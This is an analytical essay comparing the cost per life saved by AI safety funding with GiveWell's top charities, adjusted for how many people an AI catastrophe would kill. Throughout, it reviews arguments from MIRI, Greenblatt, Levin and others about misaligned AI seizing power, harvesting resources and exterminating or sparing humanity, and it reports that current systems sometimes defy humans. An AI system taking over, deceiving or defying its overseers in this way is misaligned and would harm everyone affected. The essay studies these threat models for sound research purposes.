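# Does AI safety spending still save lives more cheaply than top charities if most AI catastrophes are not extinction?

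## The standard estimate and how to recompute it for several outcomes

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a disaster, especially one in which AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people can no longer stop them. Some of the money for it comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good per dollar. Their best-known argument for this spending depends on longtermism, the view that present choices should give great weight to effects on future generations. On this view, even a tiny cut in the probability of a catastrophe is very valuable if the catastrophe would prevent thousands of generations from existing.

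A simpler, near-termist argument counts only effects on people alive today. Roughly 8 billion people are alive now. If an AI catastrophe would kill all of them, slightly reducing its probability would save millions of lives on average, and AI safety spending might then save lives more cheaply than the best health charities. Academic economists have used this approach too. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) values only existing lives and treats the danger from AI like any other risk of death. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so by this reckoning avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Matching health charities in poor countries is much harder, because they save lives for a few thousand dollars each.

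The near-termist argument for AI safety spending holds only to the extent that AI catastrophes kill people. Several outcomes that worry researchers would leave many people alive, and some would kill no one. How much of the advantage over health charities remains if we count only the deaths each outcome would cause?

### What the words cover

Extinction means that every human dies. A partial die-off means that a large share of humanity dies, but not everyone. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control of their future to AI systems, whether or not many people die. One way this could happen is an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals differ from what people intended) seize effectively all power. After a takeover, the systems might kill everyone, some people, or nobody.

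These categories overlap, since a takeover that killed half of humanity would be both a partial die-off and a case of disempowerment. The sum is still correct as long as it counts each scenario once, with its own death toll.

Existential catastrophe is the broadest of these terms, covering extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, including disempowerment without deaths. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes into three forms: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Usage is not settled. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves surveys four broad approaches to defining the phrase, only one of which defines it in terms of human extinction.

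Ord's broad definition suits longtermists, because a permanent dystopia may destroy about as much of the future's value as extinction does. Anyone counting deaths among people alive today has to use the definition more carefully, since a dystopia might kill hardly any of them.

### GiveWell's four figures

The figures for top charities come from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for the programmes that save or improve lives most cheaply. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, lists four charities, each with an average cost per life saved for the funding that GiveWell directed to it from 2022 to 2024.

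Helen Keller Intl's vitamin A program is the cheapest, at $3,500 per life saved by GiveWell's estimate. It gives supplements to children under five for about $2 per child per year. Malaria Consortium gives children preventive medicine during the four months when malaria infection is most common, at $7 per child and $4,000 per life saved. In northern Nigeria, New Incentives pays caregivers who bring babies to clinics for routine vaccinations, at about $146 per infant vaccinated and $4,500 per life saved. The Against Malaria Foundation provides bed nets at about $6 per net and $5,500 per life saved.

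The global health benchmark is $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved. GiveWell rounds its estimates up to the nearest $500 and averages over many grants, so small differences between programmes mean little. The estimates also change between editions. GiveWell put Malaria Consortium at $4,500 for 2021 to 2023 and now puts it at $4,000.

A bed net costs $6, but saving a life costs $5,500, or roughly 900 nets (own arithmetic), because most children who sleep under a net would have survived without it. So a bed-net donor, like an AI safety donor, is buying small chances of saving people. But the bed-net donor buys a great many independent chances, and can be fairly sure that some will save a life. GiveWell rates the evidence behind three of its four programmes as exceptionally strong and the evidence behind the fourth, vitamin A, as very strong. No AI safety estimate has comparable evidence behind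 it.

### Where $375 comes from

In 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland tested a claim then popular in effective altruism, that existential risks deserve priority even from people who give future generations no weight. He suspected the claim was too convenient. He made short calculations of the cost per life saved, counting only current lives. The AI calculation needed four inputs.

He took the cost from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. By his account, it had estimated some years earlier that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. He did not know how many years of spending this would require, so he assumed 30, for a total of $3 billion. It was also unclear whether "1%" meant one percentage point or 1% of the existing risk. He assumed the latter, which he thought was more reasonable.

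He used Ord's estimate for the risk itself. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* reproduces Ord's table of estimates for the next hundred years, which puts the risk from unaligned artificial intelligence at about 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. The last input was a world population of 8 billion.

A hundredth of 10% is 0.1%, and 0.1% of 8 billion people is 8 million lives. Dividing $3 billion by 8 million gives $375 per life. Lifland compared this with a GiveWell figure of $4,500, which makes AI safety twelve times cheaper. At $4,500 per life, $3 billion spent on health programmes would save about 670,000 people (own arithmetic).

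The 8 million is an average over possibilities. If every AI catastrophe killed everyone, the $3 billion would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 8 billion people and would otherwise save no one. Only a donor who is indifferent to risk would value that the same as saving 8 million people for certain. Many people are not indifferent to risk, and assuming a different death toll will not settle the question for them.

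All the inputs are somewhat doubtful, and the price is the least well sourced. In a 2017 profile for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin put annual funding at $10 million, a tenth of what Lifland used, and judged that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%. The ambiguity about the 1% matters as much. If Lifland had read it as a whole percentage point, his answer would have been $37.50 (own arithmetic).

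Ord's 10% is also one guess among many, and 80,000 Hours calls his estimates very rough. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, its 2022 profile, gives about the same number but notes that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%. With Lifland's other inputs held fixed, a 50% risk gives $75 per life and a 0.5% risk gives $7,500 (own arithmetic). At $7,500, AI safety costs more per life than any of GiveWell's four programmes, even before adjusting for how many people a catastrophe would kill.

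For a strict near-termist, who counts only people alive now, the right population figure depends on when the catastrophe happens. Ord's 10% covers a century, during which most people now alive will die of something else. Eight billion is therefore right for a catastrophe next year but much too high for one in 2090, when those still alive will also be old and have fewer years to lose. The correction is small if the danger is concentrated in the next decade or two, and larger the later it comes.

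Lifland reported that existential-risk work and near-term work were approximately equal in cost-effectiveness. He explained in a note that "approximately" meant within one or two orders of magnitude (a factor of 10 to 100), because so many of the underlying estimates were fragile. A twelvefold gap is within that range. He concluded that AI safety was not clearly the better buy for someone who cares only about people alive now, and that giving it strong priority may require caring about future people as well.

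His $375 estimate is still useful because it is simple and its inputs are easy to see. It serves below as the reference estimate for showing how much different death tolls change the cost per life saved. It does not represent current knowledge about what AI safety money buys. It is an extinction-only estimate, meaning a cost per life saved that counts every catastrophe as killing everyone.

Lifland made that simplification for AI, counting all 8 billion people as killed, but not for nuclear war. He assumed a 40% chance of nuclear war over the century, an average toll of 5 billion deaths, and a cost of $25 billion to cut the risk by a hundredth, which gives $1,250 per life saved. Counting all 8 billion people as killed would have given about $780 (own arithmetic).

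### The formula for several outcomes

Extending the nuclear treatment to AI takes one formula. Let C be the money spent and N the number of people alive. Number the possible outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on, making sure that no scenario falls under two of them. For each outcome, let Δp be the amount by which the spending lowers its probability, and d the share of living people who die if it happens. Then:

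cost per life saved = C ÷ [N × (Δp₁d₁ + Δp₂d₂ + Δp₃d₃ + …)]

The value of d is 1 for extinction, 0 for disempowerment in which nobody dies, and somewhere in between for a partial die-off. If extinction is the only outcome on the list, the formula reduces to Lifland's calculation.

Suppose, for illustration, that Ord's 10% consists of 5 percentage points of extinction, 3 of a partial die-off that kills 40% of people, and 2 of disempowerment without deaths. If the $3 billion cuts each risk by 1% of its value, the probabilities fall by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 percentage points. Multiplying each fall by the share of people that outcome would kill gives 0.05, 0.012 and 0, a total of 0.062 percentage points. Applied to 8 billion people, that is 4.96 million lives, at about $605 per life (own arithmetic).

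There is a shortcut. Define the mean death share as the fraction of living people who can expect to die if the catastrophe happens, averaged over its possible outcomes. With P for the total probability of catastrophe and p for the probability of each outcome,

mean death share = (p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …) ÷ P

In the example it is 6.2 ÷ 10, or 62%. Now suppose that the spending cuts every outcome by the same fraction r. Each Δp equals r × p, so the sum in the cost formula becomes r × P × the mean death share. The cost per life is therefore C ÷ (N × r × P), which is exactly the extinction-only estimate, divided by the mean death share:

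cost per life saved = extinction-only estimate ÷ mean death share

Dividing $375 by 0.62 again gives $605. A mean death share of one half doubles the cost per life, and a share of one tenth multiplies it by ten.

The shortcut depends on the proportional cut, which real spending may not produce. If the total fall is still a tenth of a percentage point, as in Lifland's calculation, but all of it comes out of extinction, the cost goes back to $375. If all of it comes out of disempowerment without deaths, the money saves no lives. A project could even save lives without changing the total probability of existential catastrophe, by making AI systems that seize power more likely to spare the people under them. The long formula handles all of these cases, with a negative Δp for any outcome that becomes more likely. Proportional cuts are a strong assumption, but a reasonable default when nobody knows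 which outcomes a given grant would prevent.

### The break-even death share

Since the cost per life rises as the mean death share falls, there is a point at which AI safety spending and the global health benchmark cost the same. Setting the extinction-only estimate divided by the mean death share equal to GiveWell's figure, and rearranging, gives the break-even death share:

break-even death share = extinction-only estimate ÷ GiveWell's cost per life

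| Programme | GiveWell's cost per life saved | Break-even death share at $375 (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 11% |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $4,000 | 9% |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $4,500 | 8% |
| Bed nets | $5,500 | 7% |

These thresholds are low. AI safety costs less than $4,500 per life saved as long as a catastrophe would kill, on average, more than about 670 million of the 8 billion people now alive. If every existential catastrophe killed either everyone or no one, only about one in twelve would need to be an extinction (own arithmetic). On Lifland's inputs, someone can therefore believe that most AI catastrophes would leave most people alive and still find AI safety cheaper per life saved.

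That result depends heavily on Lifland's inputs. He would have regarded a tenfold error in his $375 extinction-only cost as ordinary. If the true cost is $3,750, the break-even death share rises to 83% against the $4,500 programme and 68% against bed nets. Against vitamin A it passes 100%, so AI safety loses whatever the death toll. If the true cost is a hundred times his estimate, AI safety loses to all four programmes even when every catastrophe is extinction (own arithmetic). The death share decides the comparison only when the other inputs leave it close. The comparison isn't close at $375, so a reader who trusts that figure would have to think AI catastrophes are extremely survivable to favour the charities.

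People who survive a takeover might lead good lives under AI rule or miserable ones. The survivor loss is the fraction of their remaining lives' value that they lose, and counting only lives saved treats it as zero. This omission makes no difference when everyone dies, since there are no survivors. It matters most when the mean death share is low, which is also when the comparison with GiveWell is closest.

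### Which way the correction goes

The mean death share can only make AI safety look more expensive, but counting survivable outcomes can either weaken or strengthen the near-termist case, depending on what the starting probability measures.

Lifland multiplied a probability of existential catastrophe by the whole population, which counts people in an unrecoverable dystopia as if they had died. Splitting that probability by outcome can only lower the estimated number of lives saved, because no outcome kills more than everyone. Any probability moved from "everyone dies" to an outcome with survivors reduces the estimate and raises the cost per life saved.

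Suppose instead that the estimate starts from the probability of human extinction. That probability excludes catastrophes that some people survive, so adding them, each with its own probability, raises the number of expected deaths. If the spending also reduces those deaths, it saves more lives and the cost per life falls.

80,000 Hours worked through a case like this for all sources of risk together. With 10 billion people alive at mid-century, a 3% chance of extinction means 300 million expected deaths. A survey suggested more than a 10% chance, over the next century, of a catastrophe that kills over a billion people, which 80,000 Hours counted as at least another 100 million expected deaths. The total is a third higher than for extinction alone, so if spending reduced both risks by the same fraction, the cost per life would fall by a quarter (own arithmetic). But extinction also kills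 over a billion people, so the surveyed 10% may already include it. That would leave about 7 percentage points for catastrophes short of extinction, and the minimum addition would be 70 million (own arithmetic). The cost per life would still fall, but by less, which is why the outcomes in the formula must not overlap.

The two procedures are easy to mix up. Extinction kills everyone, so its probability needs no adjustment for survivors. If someone reads of a 5% chance of human extinction from AI and multiplies it by a mean death share of one half, because many AI catastrophes might leave survivors, they count only half the expected deaths from extinction. The deaths from partial catastrophes would still have to be added.

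One problem is that published probabilities are often vague about which outcomes they cover. In a survey reported by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, but that category could include much else. Wiblin wrote of a 1 to 10% risk of a "serious catastrophe", which could include events far less severe than an existential one. If Lifland's cost figure comes from the same line of estimates, he combined the cost of reducing the risk of a serious catastrophe with Ord's probability of an existential catastrophe, and then applied the death toll of extinction.

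Ord's 10% is a probability of existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours points out that his definition would include a disaster from which the species never truly recovers, even if some humans survive. Splitting the 10% between extinction and such disasters therefore raises the cost above $375. But the 10% leaves out any AI catastrophe from which civilisation recovers, even one that kills a billion people, because Ord's definition doesn't count it as existential. A near-termist counts those deaths as much as any others. Including them requires a separate probability, which Ord's 10% does not supply. If that probability is large enough, it could offset the whole increase in cost.

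## The view that an AI takeover kills nearly everyone

If an AI takeover would kill almost everyone, Lifland's simplification of counting every catastrophe as extinction introduces little error. If catastrophes kill 95% of people on average, his $375 per life becomes $395 (own arithmetic). The best-known defenders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. In the title of their 2025 book, *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, "it" is superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in every kind of thinking, and they mean "everyone" literally.

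*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review for The Argument, identifies three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely pursue something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. The second premise matters most for the mean death share because it concerns what happens to people once an AI is in charge. Critics have often attacked other parts of the argument. A reviewer in Lawfare objects that the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Someone could agree that all three are open and still expect a successful takeover to kill everyone.

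### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI indifferent to humans would not leave them alone, partly because plants, animals and people contain energy it could use. The sun offers far more, but the AI would have no reason to choose between the two, and would harvest living things as long as they yield more energy than it takes to collect them. Capturing the sun's output would also freeze the Earth, so people would die even if the AI didn't harvest them.

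Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, which might be a real threat to the first. He expects that killing people would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent this. In *The Problem*, a general statement of its position, MIRI says that an AI could also kill people without being hostile to them. Machinery that copies itself exponentially could give off enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

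Being useful would not protect people for long. Economists since Ricardo have known that a country can gain by trading with a less productive one, and some optimists infer that AI systems would keep humans around as trading partners. MIRI replies that once cars could do horses' work, people stopped "trading" with horses and sent the surplus to glue factories. Soares notes that the remaining horses are there because some humans like them. He and Yudkowsky argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that a superintelligence would find a better tool than a human for almost any task.

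Survival would then depend on the AI's goals giving some weight to people, and the argument from indifference doesn't show that they would give none. Soares accepted this when commenters pressed him. He had meant to show only that a completely indifferent AI kills us, and he agreed that the case for expecting indifference has to be made separately. Whether the AI would be completely indifferent matters a lot, because sparing humanity might take so few of a superintelligence's resources that even slight concern for people would be enough.

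In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not let Earth keep its sunlight just because this would take only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's output. He compares this to Bernard Arnault, who does not give $77 to everyone who would like it, even though $77 is the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune. This is a good argument against the view that the size of the solar system makes us safe, but it does not address the possibility that an AI would care about humans a little, since Arnault does buy things for $77 when he wants them.

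In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target. Even if an AI acquired some preference for preserving humans, its other preferences would distort that one, much as people who love nature might still want to rid it of agonising parasites. Such an AI might keep an edited version of humanity, copy human brains into a simulation, or grant wishes without safeguards until someone wished for humanity's destruction.

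These examples support a bleak view of the future better than they support a death share near 100%. In several of them, people now alive survive, at least for a time, under conditions nobody would choose. Keeping people alive is much easier than making them flourish, so an argument that an AI would fail to make people flourish does not show that it would fail to keep them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect none of these futures, and that even a small "terrarium" of happy humans is unlikely. But that view depends on their broader claim that AI systems won't care about us at all, which is the point in dispute.

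Part of the disagreement is over what counts as killing, so two people could expect the same future and report different death tolls for it. Soares counts it as killing if an AI replaces people with an optimised imitation of humanity. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the same post, did not count it as killing if an AI preserves everyone's brain and revives them later.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term. That figure combines the chance of a takeover with the chance that a takeover leads to extinction. If extinction comes through a takeover, at least 90% of takeovers must end in it. The mean death share is then at least 90%, and the reference estimate rises to at most $417 (own arithmetic).

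The probability makes a much larger difference. Replacing Ord's 10% with 90%, while keeping Lifland's other inputs, cuts the cost to about $42 per life (own arithmetic). But MIRI would not accept those other inputs. Its researchers doubt that even a well-funded crash programme could find a working way to align superintelligence, and they want governments to halt its development instead. Someone who shares their pessimism about survival may therefore think that $3 billion of ordinary safety research buys much less than a 1% cut in the risk.

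People outside MIRI also fear extinction. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. We can't tell from that figure how many takeovers would stop short of extinction, and Hubinger could hold it while expecting most people to survive a typical takeover.

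### Killing almost everyone without a takeover

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. They define omnicide as an event that kills all or almost all humans, and sort such events by who intended the killing: no one, states, institutions such as companies, individuals, or AI systems. They illustrate each of the five categories with a story.

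In the scenario where no one intends to kill humanity, machines dominate the economy and politics until farming is no longer profitable, and most people starve as infrastructure for machines replaces farmland. In another, states automate their military responses, which escalate faster than leaders can stop them and kill everyone. In the other three, robotics companies go to war with governments, small groups that want humanity dead use AI to plan an attack, and AI systems seize power and eventually exterminate everyone.

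Critch and Tsimerman present these as possibilities and give no probabilities. The five categories are exhaustive only because any omnicide must be either unintended or intended by someone. The taxonomy leaves out catastrophes that kill, for example, a third of humanity, so it cannot be used to estimate the average share of people an AI catastrophe would kill. In three of the five categories, humans intend the killing. Such deaths need not involve a takeover, and Ord's 10% for unaligned AI may leave them out. If safety spending also made them less likely, the lives saved would be in addition to Lifland's 8 million.

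Whether a takeover kills everyone or almost everyone hardly matters to a near-termist. If 1% of people (80 million) survived, the reference estimate would rise only from $375 to $379 (own arithmetic). A longtermist could see an enormous difference, because 80 million people might rebuild. Critch and Tsimerman also leave aside extinction through falling birth rates, which would end the species without killing anyone now alive.

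The timing of the deaths matters more. In their story about AI intent, a war over AI rule kills a large part of humanity, and the survivors live pleasantly under the AI systems that won. Those systems exterminate the survivors later, once machines can run the economy without people. A death count at the end of the war would therefore show a partial die-off. If the extermination took sixty years to arrive, few of today's adults would still be alive when it happened.

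### Levin's case for few deaths or nearly all

In 2026 the researcher John Clark Levin published a reply to Greenblatt, who expects about half of humanity to die in a takeover. Levin's estimate is much higher. He thinks Greenblatt gives too much weight to intermediate death tolls, and that an advanced AI would probably kill either very few people or practically everyone.

He first argues that MIRI's scenario, in which people die as a by-product of runaway industry, is unlikely because humans who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately. They would either defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them. He sees few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions and then tolerates the rest.

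The argument that an AI would exterminate people to stop them resisting works best for an AI that could win a war against them but might also lose it. A weaker AI would lose, and a much stronger one could disarm people without killing them, just as a modern state has no need to exterminate an unarmed village. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the contest to be hopelessly one-sided, so on their own assumptions resistance is a poor reason for extermination. They have to rely instead on the AI's indifference to people and the danger of rivals.

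Levin next argues that defences tend to fail all at once. Hospitals hold down deaths in a pandemic until they overflow, and then the death rate can rise more than tenfold. An army can shield civilians from a genocidal enemy, but massacres follow if it collapses. He expects human defences against a hostile superintelligence to behave the same way, with power grids, factories, hospitals and armies protecting people up to some point and then failing together.

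Collapse explains why a death toll might jump, but not why it would reach 100%. A disease that kills 1% of the population while hospitals function and 10% after they fail would still leave 90% alive. No pandemic or genocide has come close to killing the whole species. For collapse to end in extinction, an attacker would have to keep killing the survivors, so Levin has to return to the AI's motives.

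He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its options calmly. He writes that when current systems defy humans, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or openly malicious persona. An AI like that might kill everyone even if sparing them would take few resources. This is a fair challenge to arguments that assume an AI would calculate calmly, but erratic behaviour could also save people, since an unstable system might abandon an extermination halfway or bungle it.

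### Does the air-crash analogy hold?

Levin argues by analogy with airliner accidents that an AI takeover is unlikely to kill about half of humanity. Most airliner accidents, he says, kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, roughly half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill a middling share such as 35% or 50%. An aircraft can hit the ground at many speeds and angles, but few of them produce forces that kill about half the passengers. He thinks the possible combinations of an AI's powers and intentions are similar, in that many would kill almost nobody, many others would kill everybody, and few would kill a share in between.

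The strip is thinner when the potential victims are more alike. Passengers sit in the same cabin, have similar bodies and undergo roughly the same impact within seconds, so a small increase in force can turn an accident that most survive into one that nobody does. But humanity is spread over every climate and degree of isolation, and a catastrophe could unfold over months or years. The conditions that would kill a large city are very different from those that would kill a remote farming community, so a much wider range of conditions would produce an intermediate toll.

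Unlike a crash, an AI set on extermination could look for survivors. Levin's comparison with nuclear weapons is more useful here. Within a few decades of Hiroshima, states could destroy tens of thousands of city centres, and he expects a superintelligence to gain a similar capacity for overkill. If so, an AI that wants everyone dead is unlikely to fall short. But an AI that wants only to win may stop once it has won, even if it could kill everyone. In a comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt gave rough odds of 40% that a takeover kills more than half of humanity and 20% that it kills more than 99%. Those odds leave a 20% chance of a toll between half and 99%, which makes that range as likely as a higher toll.

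Levin's own forecast is more polarised than his aircraft analogy. He gives a 29% chance to extinction or an AI keeping a tiny remnant of humanity alive as if in a zoo, an 8% chance to a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance to it killing under 1%. Extinction or near-extinction therefore accounts for 78% of the cases in which more than 1% of people die (own calculation), while only about half of fatal air accidents kill everyone on board.

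### Two averages from one forecast

Levin reports that his forecast implies about 89% expected fatalities "conditional on takeover". He does not show the calculation, but one can reproduce the figure by leaving out the 63% and assuming that the partial die-offs kill half of humanity on average. The remaining outcomes have a total probability of 37%, so the mean death share is (29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 37, or 89%. The assumption about partial die-offs makes only a modest difference. The share would be 79% if each killed just 1% of people, and almost 100% if each killed 99% (own arithmetic).

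Including the 63%, with its deaths counted as zero, leaves the numerator at 33 but raises the denominator to 100, so the average falls to 33%. In the reference estimate, an average of 89% gives a cost of about $420 per life saved, and 33% gives about $1,140 (own arithmetic). Levin's forecast and the number of deaths he expects are the same in both calculations.

Whether 33% or 89% is the right figure depends on what the 63% contains. The reference estimate starts from Ord's 10% chance of existential catastrophe, so the average must cover only existential catastrophes. If humans keep control in all of the 63%, the right figure is 89%. Dividing $375 by 0.33 would then discount for the safe outcomes twice, since Ord's 10% already excludes them. If the 63% consisted entirely of takeovers in which no one dies, the right figure would be 33%, because those takeovers would still be existential catastrophes.

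Levin sorts outcomes by death toll, not by who ends up in control, so the 63% may include some peaceful takeovers. He says the AI in the low-fatality scenarios is constrained enough or aligned well enough to do little harm, which suggests that most of these scenarios are safe. The table shows how the answer changes as more of them are counted as takeovers.

| Percentage points of the 63 that are bloodless takeovers | Mean death share (own arithmetic) | Cost per life saved (own arithmetic) |
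|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | $420 |
| 10 | 70% | $530 |
| 30 | 49% | $760 |
| 63 | 33% | $1,140 |

Every row shows a lower cost per life saved than GiveWell's cheapest programme, at $3,500. The choice of denominator would matter more if Lifland's inputs were too generous. If the extinction-only cost were $3,750, ten times his figure, AI safety would cost about $4,200 per life at a death share of 89%. That is less than vaccination incentives or bed nets but more than the other two programmes. At a death share of 33%, it would cost about $11,400, more than any of the four (own arithmetic).

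Using Levin's probabilities throughout, instead of Ord's, removes the ambiguity. A 37% chance of an event that kills 89% of people and a 100% chance of an average toll of 33% both give 2.64 billion expected deaths. If $3 billion cut the probability of each lethal outcome by a hundredth of its current value, it would save 26.4 million lives at about $114 each (own arithmetic). That cost per life is less than a third of the reference estimate, even though Levin allows for survivors and Lifland did not, because Levin puts the chance of a lethal outcome far above Ord's 10%.

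## The view that about half of humanity dies

Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate Levin was answering, expects an AI takeover to kill about half of the people now alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he puts the chance that a takeover leads to human extinction at about 25%. Both figures are conditional on a takeover happening.

Greenblatt agrees with Soares that an AI with no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of its industry. But he thinks an AI would probably have a reason, and that even a weak one could be enough because sparing people would use so few of its resources. He calls his essay low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He estimates each cause of death separately, so a reader who rejects one of his numbers can replace it and recalculate the total.

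### What sparing humanity would cost

If an AI set out to use as much of the universe as it could, its spreading factories would make Earth uninhabitable, perhaps by boiling the oceans. To keep people alive, it would first have to build shelters and move everyone into them. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Some distant galaxies would move out of reach during the delay because the universe is expanding, but he thinks the loss is probably well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could ultimately use.

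Keeping Earth habitable would take more of the AI's resources, since it would have to do more of its building in space. Greenblatt guesses that this would delay the AI by under three years, and probably under one, which is still a loss of roughly a billionth of its resources. Uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running the scans as software, might take a trillionth. In each case, most of the loss comes from the initial delay. Even giving humanity a whole star afterwards would take a negligible share.

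Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training method that made ChatGPT possible, made the same argument in a reply to Soares. He guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he pointed out that people would spend more than that on things they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well. Anyone confident that an AI would kill everyone for resources therefore has to be confident that it would care about people even less than we care about such things.

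Greenblatt sees two reasons an AI might have a weak motive to spare people. It might care about them a little because of preferences it acquired in training, or others might reward it for sparing them. Those others could be aliens it later meets, or distant parties it can never contact, through what decision theorists call acausal trade, in which each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return. When a commenter asked how much of his optimism came from each reason, he guessed 60% from trade and 40% from intrinsic concern. By that guess, more than half of his optimism depends on conjectures about aliens and decision theory that many donors would hesitate to rely on.

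A weak motive would also fail in some circumstances. An impatient AI might consider even a month's delay a large loss. Several AI systems might be racing for resources, so any that stopped to build shelters would lose much of its share. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Or an AI might never get round to saving people, much as human organisations rarely do a good job of tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work.

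### Adding up the deaths

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI has at least a weak motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that circumstances like these override that motive. That makes it about 70% likely that the motive exists and is enough. He also gives perhaps a 30% chance that the AI has a much stronger motive and would devote more than a thousandth of its resources to keeping people alive. This would probably overcome the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. Some AI systems might also not want to expand quickly, which makes survival slightly more likely.

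He estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. On average, he expects it to kill about 30% of people. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points of that, cases where a high fraction die but some survive contribute about 7, and cases with fewer deaths contribute about another 7.

Some AI systems might aim to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing. Humans are so prominent in AI training that a system could acquire odd preferences about them. Another party might pay an AI to harm people as part of a threat. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, and puts the chance of many deaths at 8% and of extinction at 4%.

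The takeover itself could also kill people. He guesses that, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction, the takeover would kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% |
| Active motives to kill | 4% | About 7% (own arithmetic) |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | 25% |

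Greenblatt gives no average for active motives, so the 7% is based on his figures for industrial expansion. In those, the cases short of extinction kill 70% of people on average, and the same is assumed here.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, or slightly less after allowing for overlap, and he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 26 percentage points. The expected death toll is therefore 51% of humanity, or about half.

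He does not show how he reached the 35%, but his other numbers support the total. They give a person a 70% chance of surviving industrial expansion, 75% of surviving the takeover and 93% of surviving active hostility. If the three causes were independent, the chance of surviving all of them would be 49% (own arithmetic). They are probably not independent, since an AI that cared strongly about people would be safer in all three respects. This correlation would raise the average chance of survival somewhat.

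If AI catastrophes kill half of humanity on average, the reference estimate rises to $750 per life saved, a sixth of the programme's $4,500 (own arithmetic). Greenblatt's average is reasonably compatible with Ord's 10%, since both include takeovers that kill no one.

In a later, less optimistic comment, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and the chance of something like extinction to perhaps 25%. If both changes apply to industrial expansion and his other numbers stay the same, the mean share of humanity that dies rises to about 57% and the cost falls to about $660 (own arithmetic).

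### Would slight concern be enough?

One commenter accepted that saving Earth might take only a billionth of the AI's resources but denied that slight concern for humans would be enough to make the AI give them up. For an AI with a billion galaxies, that share is still a whole galaxy, with its hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than putting 1% of it toward apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly liked having humans around might always find something it liked better to do with the galaxy. The commenter argued that Greenblatt's conclusion requires assuming that the AI values variety, or that each extra galaxy is worth less to it than the last.

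Greenblatt replied that by a small amount of motivation he means a willingness to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however much they could buy. He would not count an AI that prefers a world with humans, other things being equal, but would still choose the galaxy over them. He thinks the kind of concern he describes is natural, since even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone.

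His reply clarifies what the 85% means but does not show that it is the right number. If an AI divides its wealth among different concerns, the billionth needed to keep humans alive is a very small share, so survival is more likely. If it considers each block of resources separately and puts it to its best use, the fraction is irrelevant, because humans would still have to be worth more to it than a galaxy. The small fraction is not evidence about which kind of AI we would get. The commenter thought that budgeting by fractions describes people and committees well but AI systems trained by reinforcement learning poorly. Neither he nor the commenter had direct evidence about systems powerful enough to take over.

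Trade raises a similar difficulty. Another commenter pointed out that some aliens interested in humans might pay for people to live freely, while others might prefer a frozen copy to study, or a zoo. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people regard as about as bad as death. But he estimated the chance of sufficient intrinsic concern at only about 35% in that exchange, so trade had to provide most of the motive.

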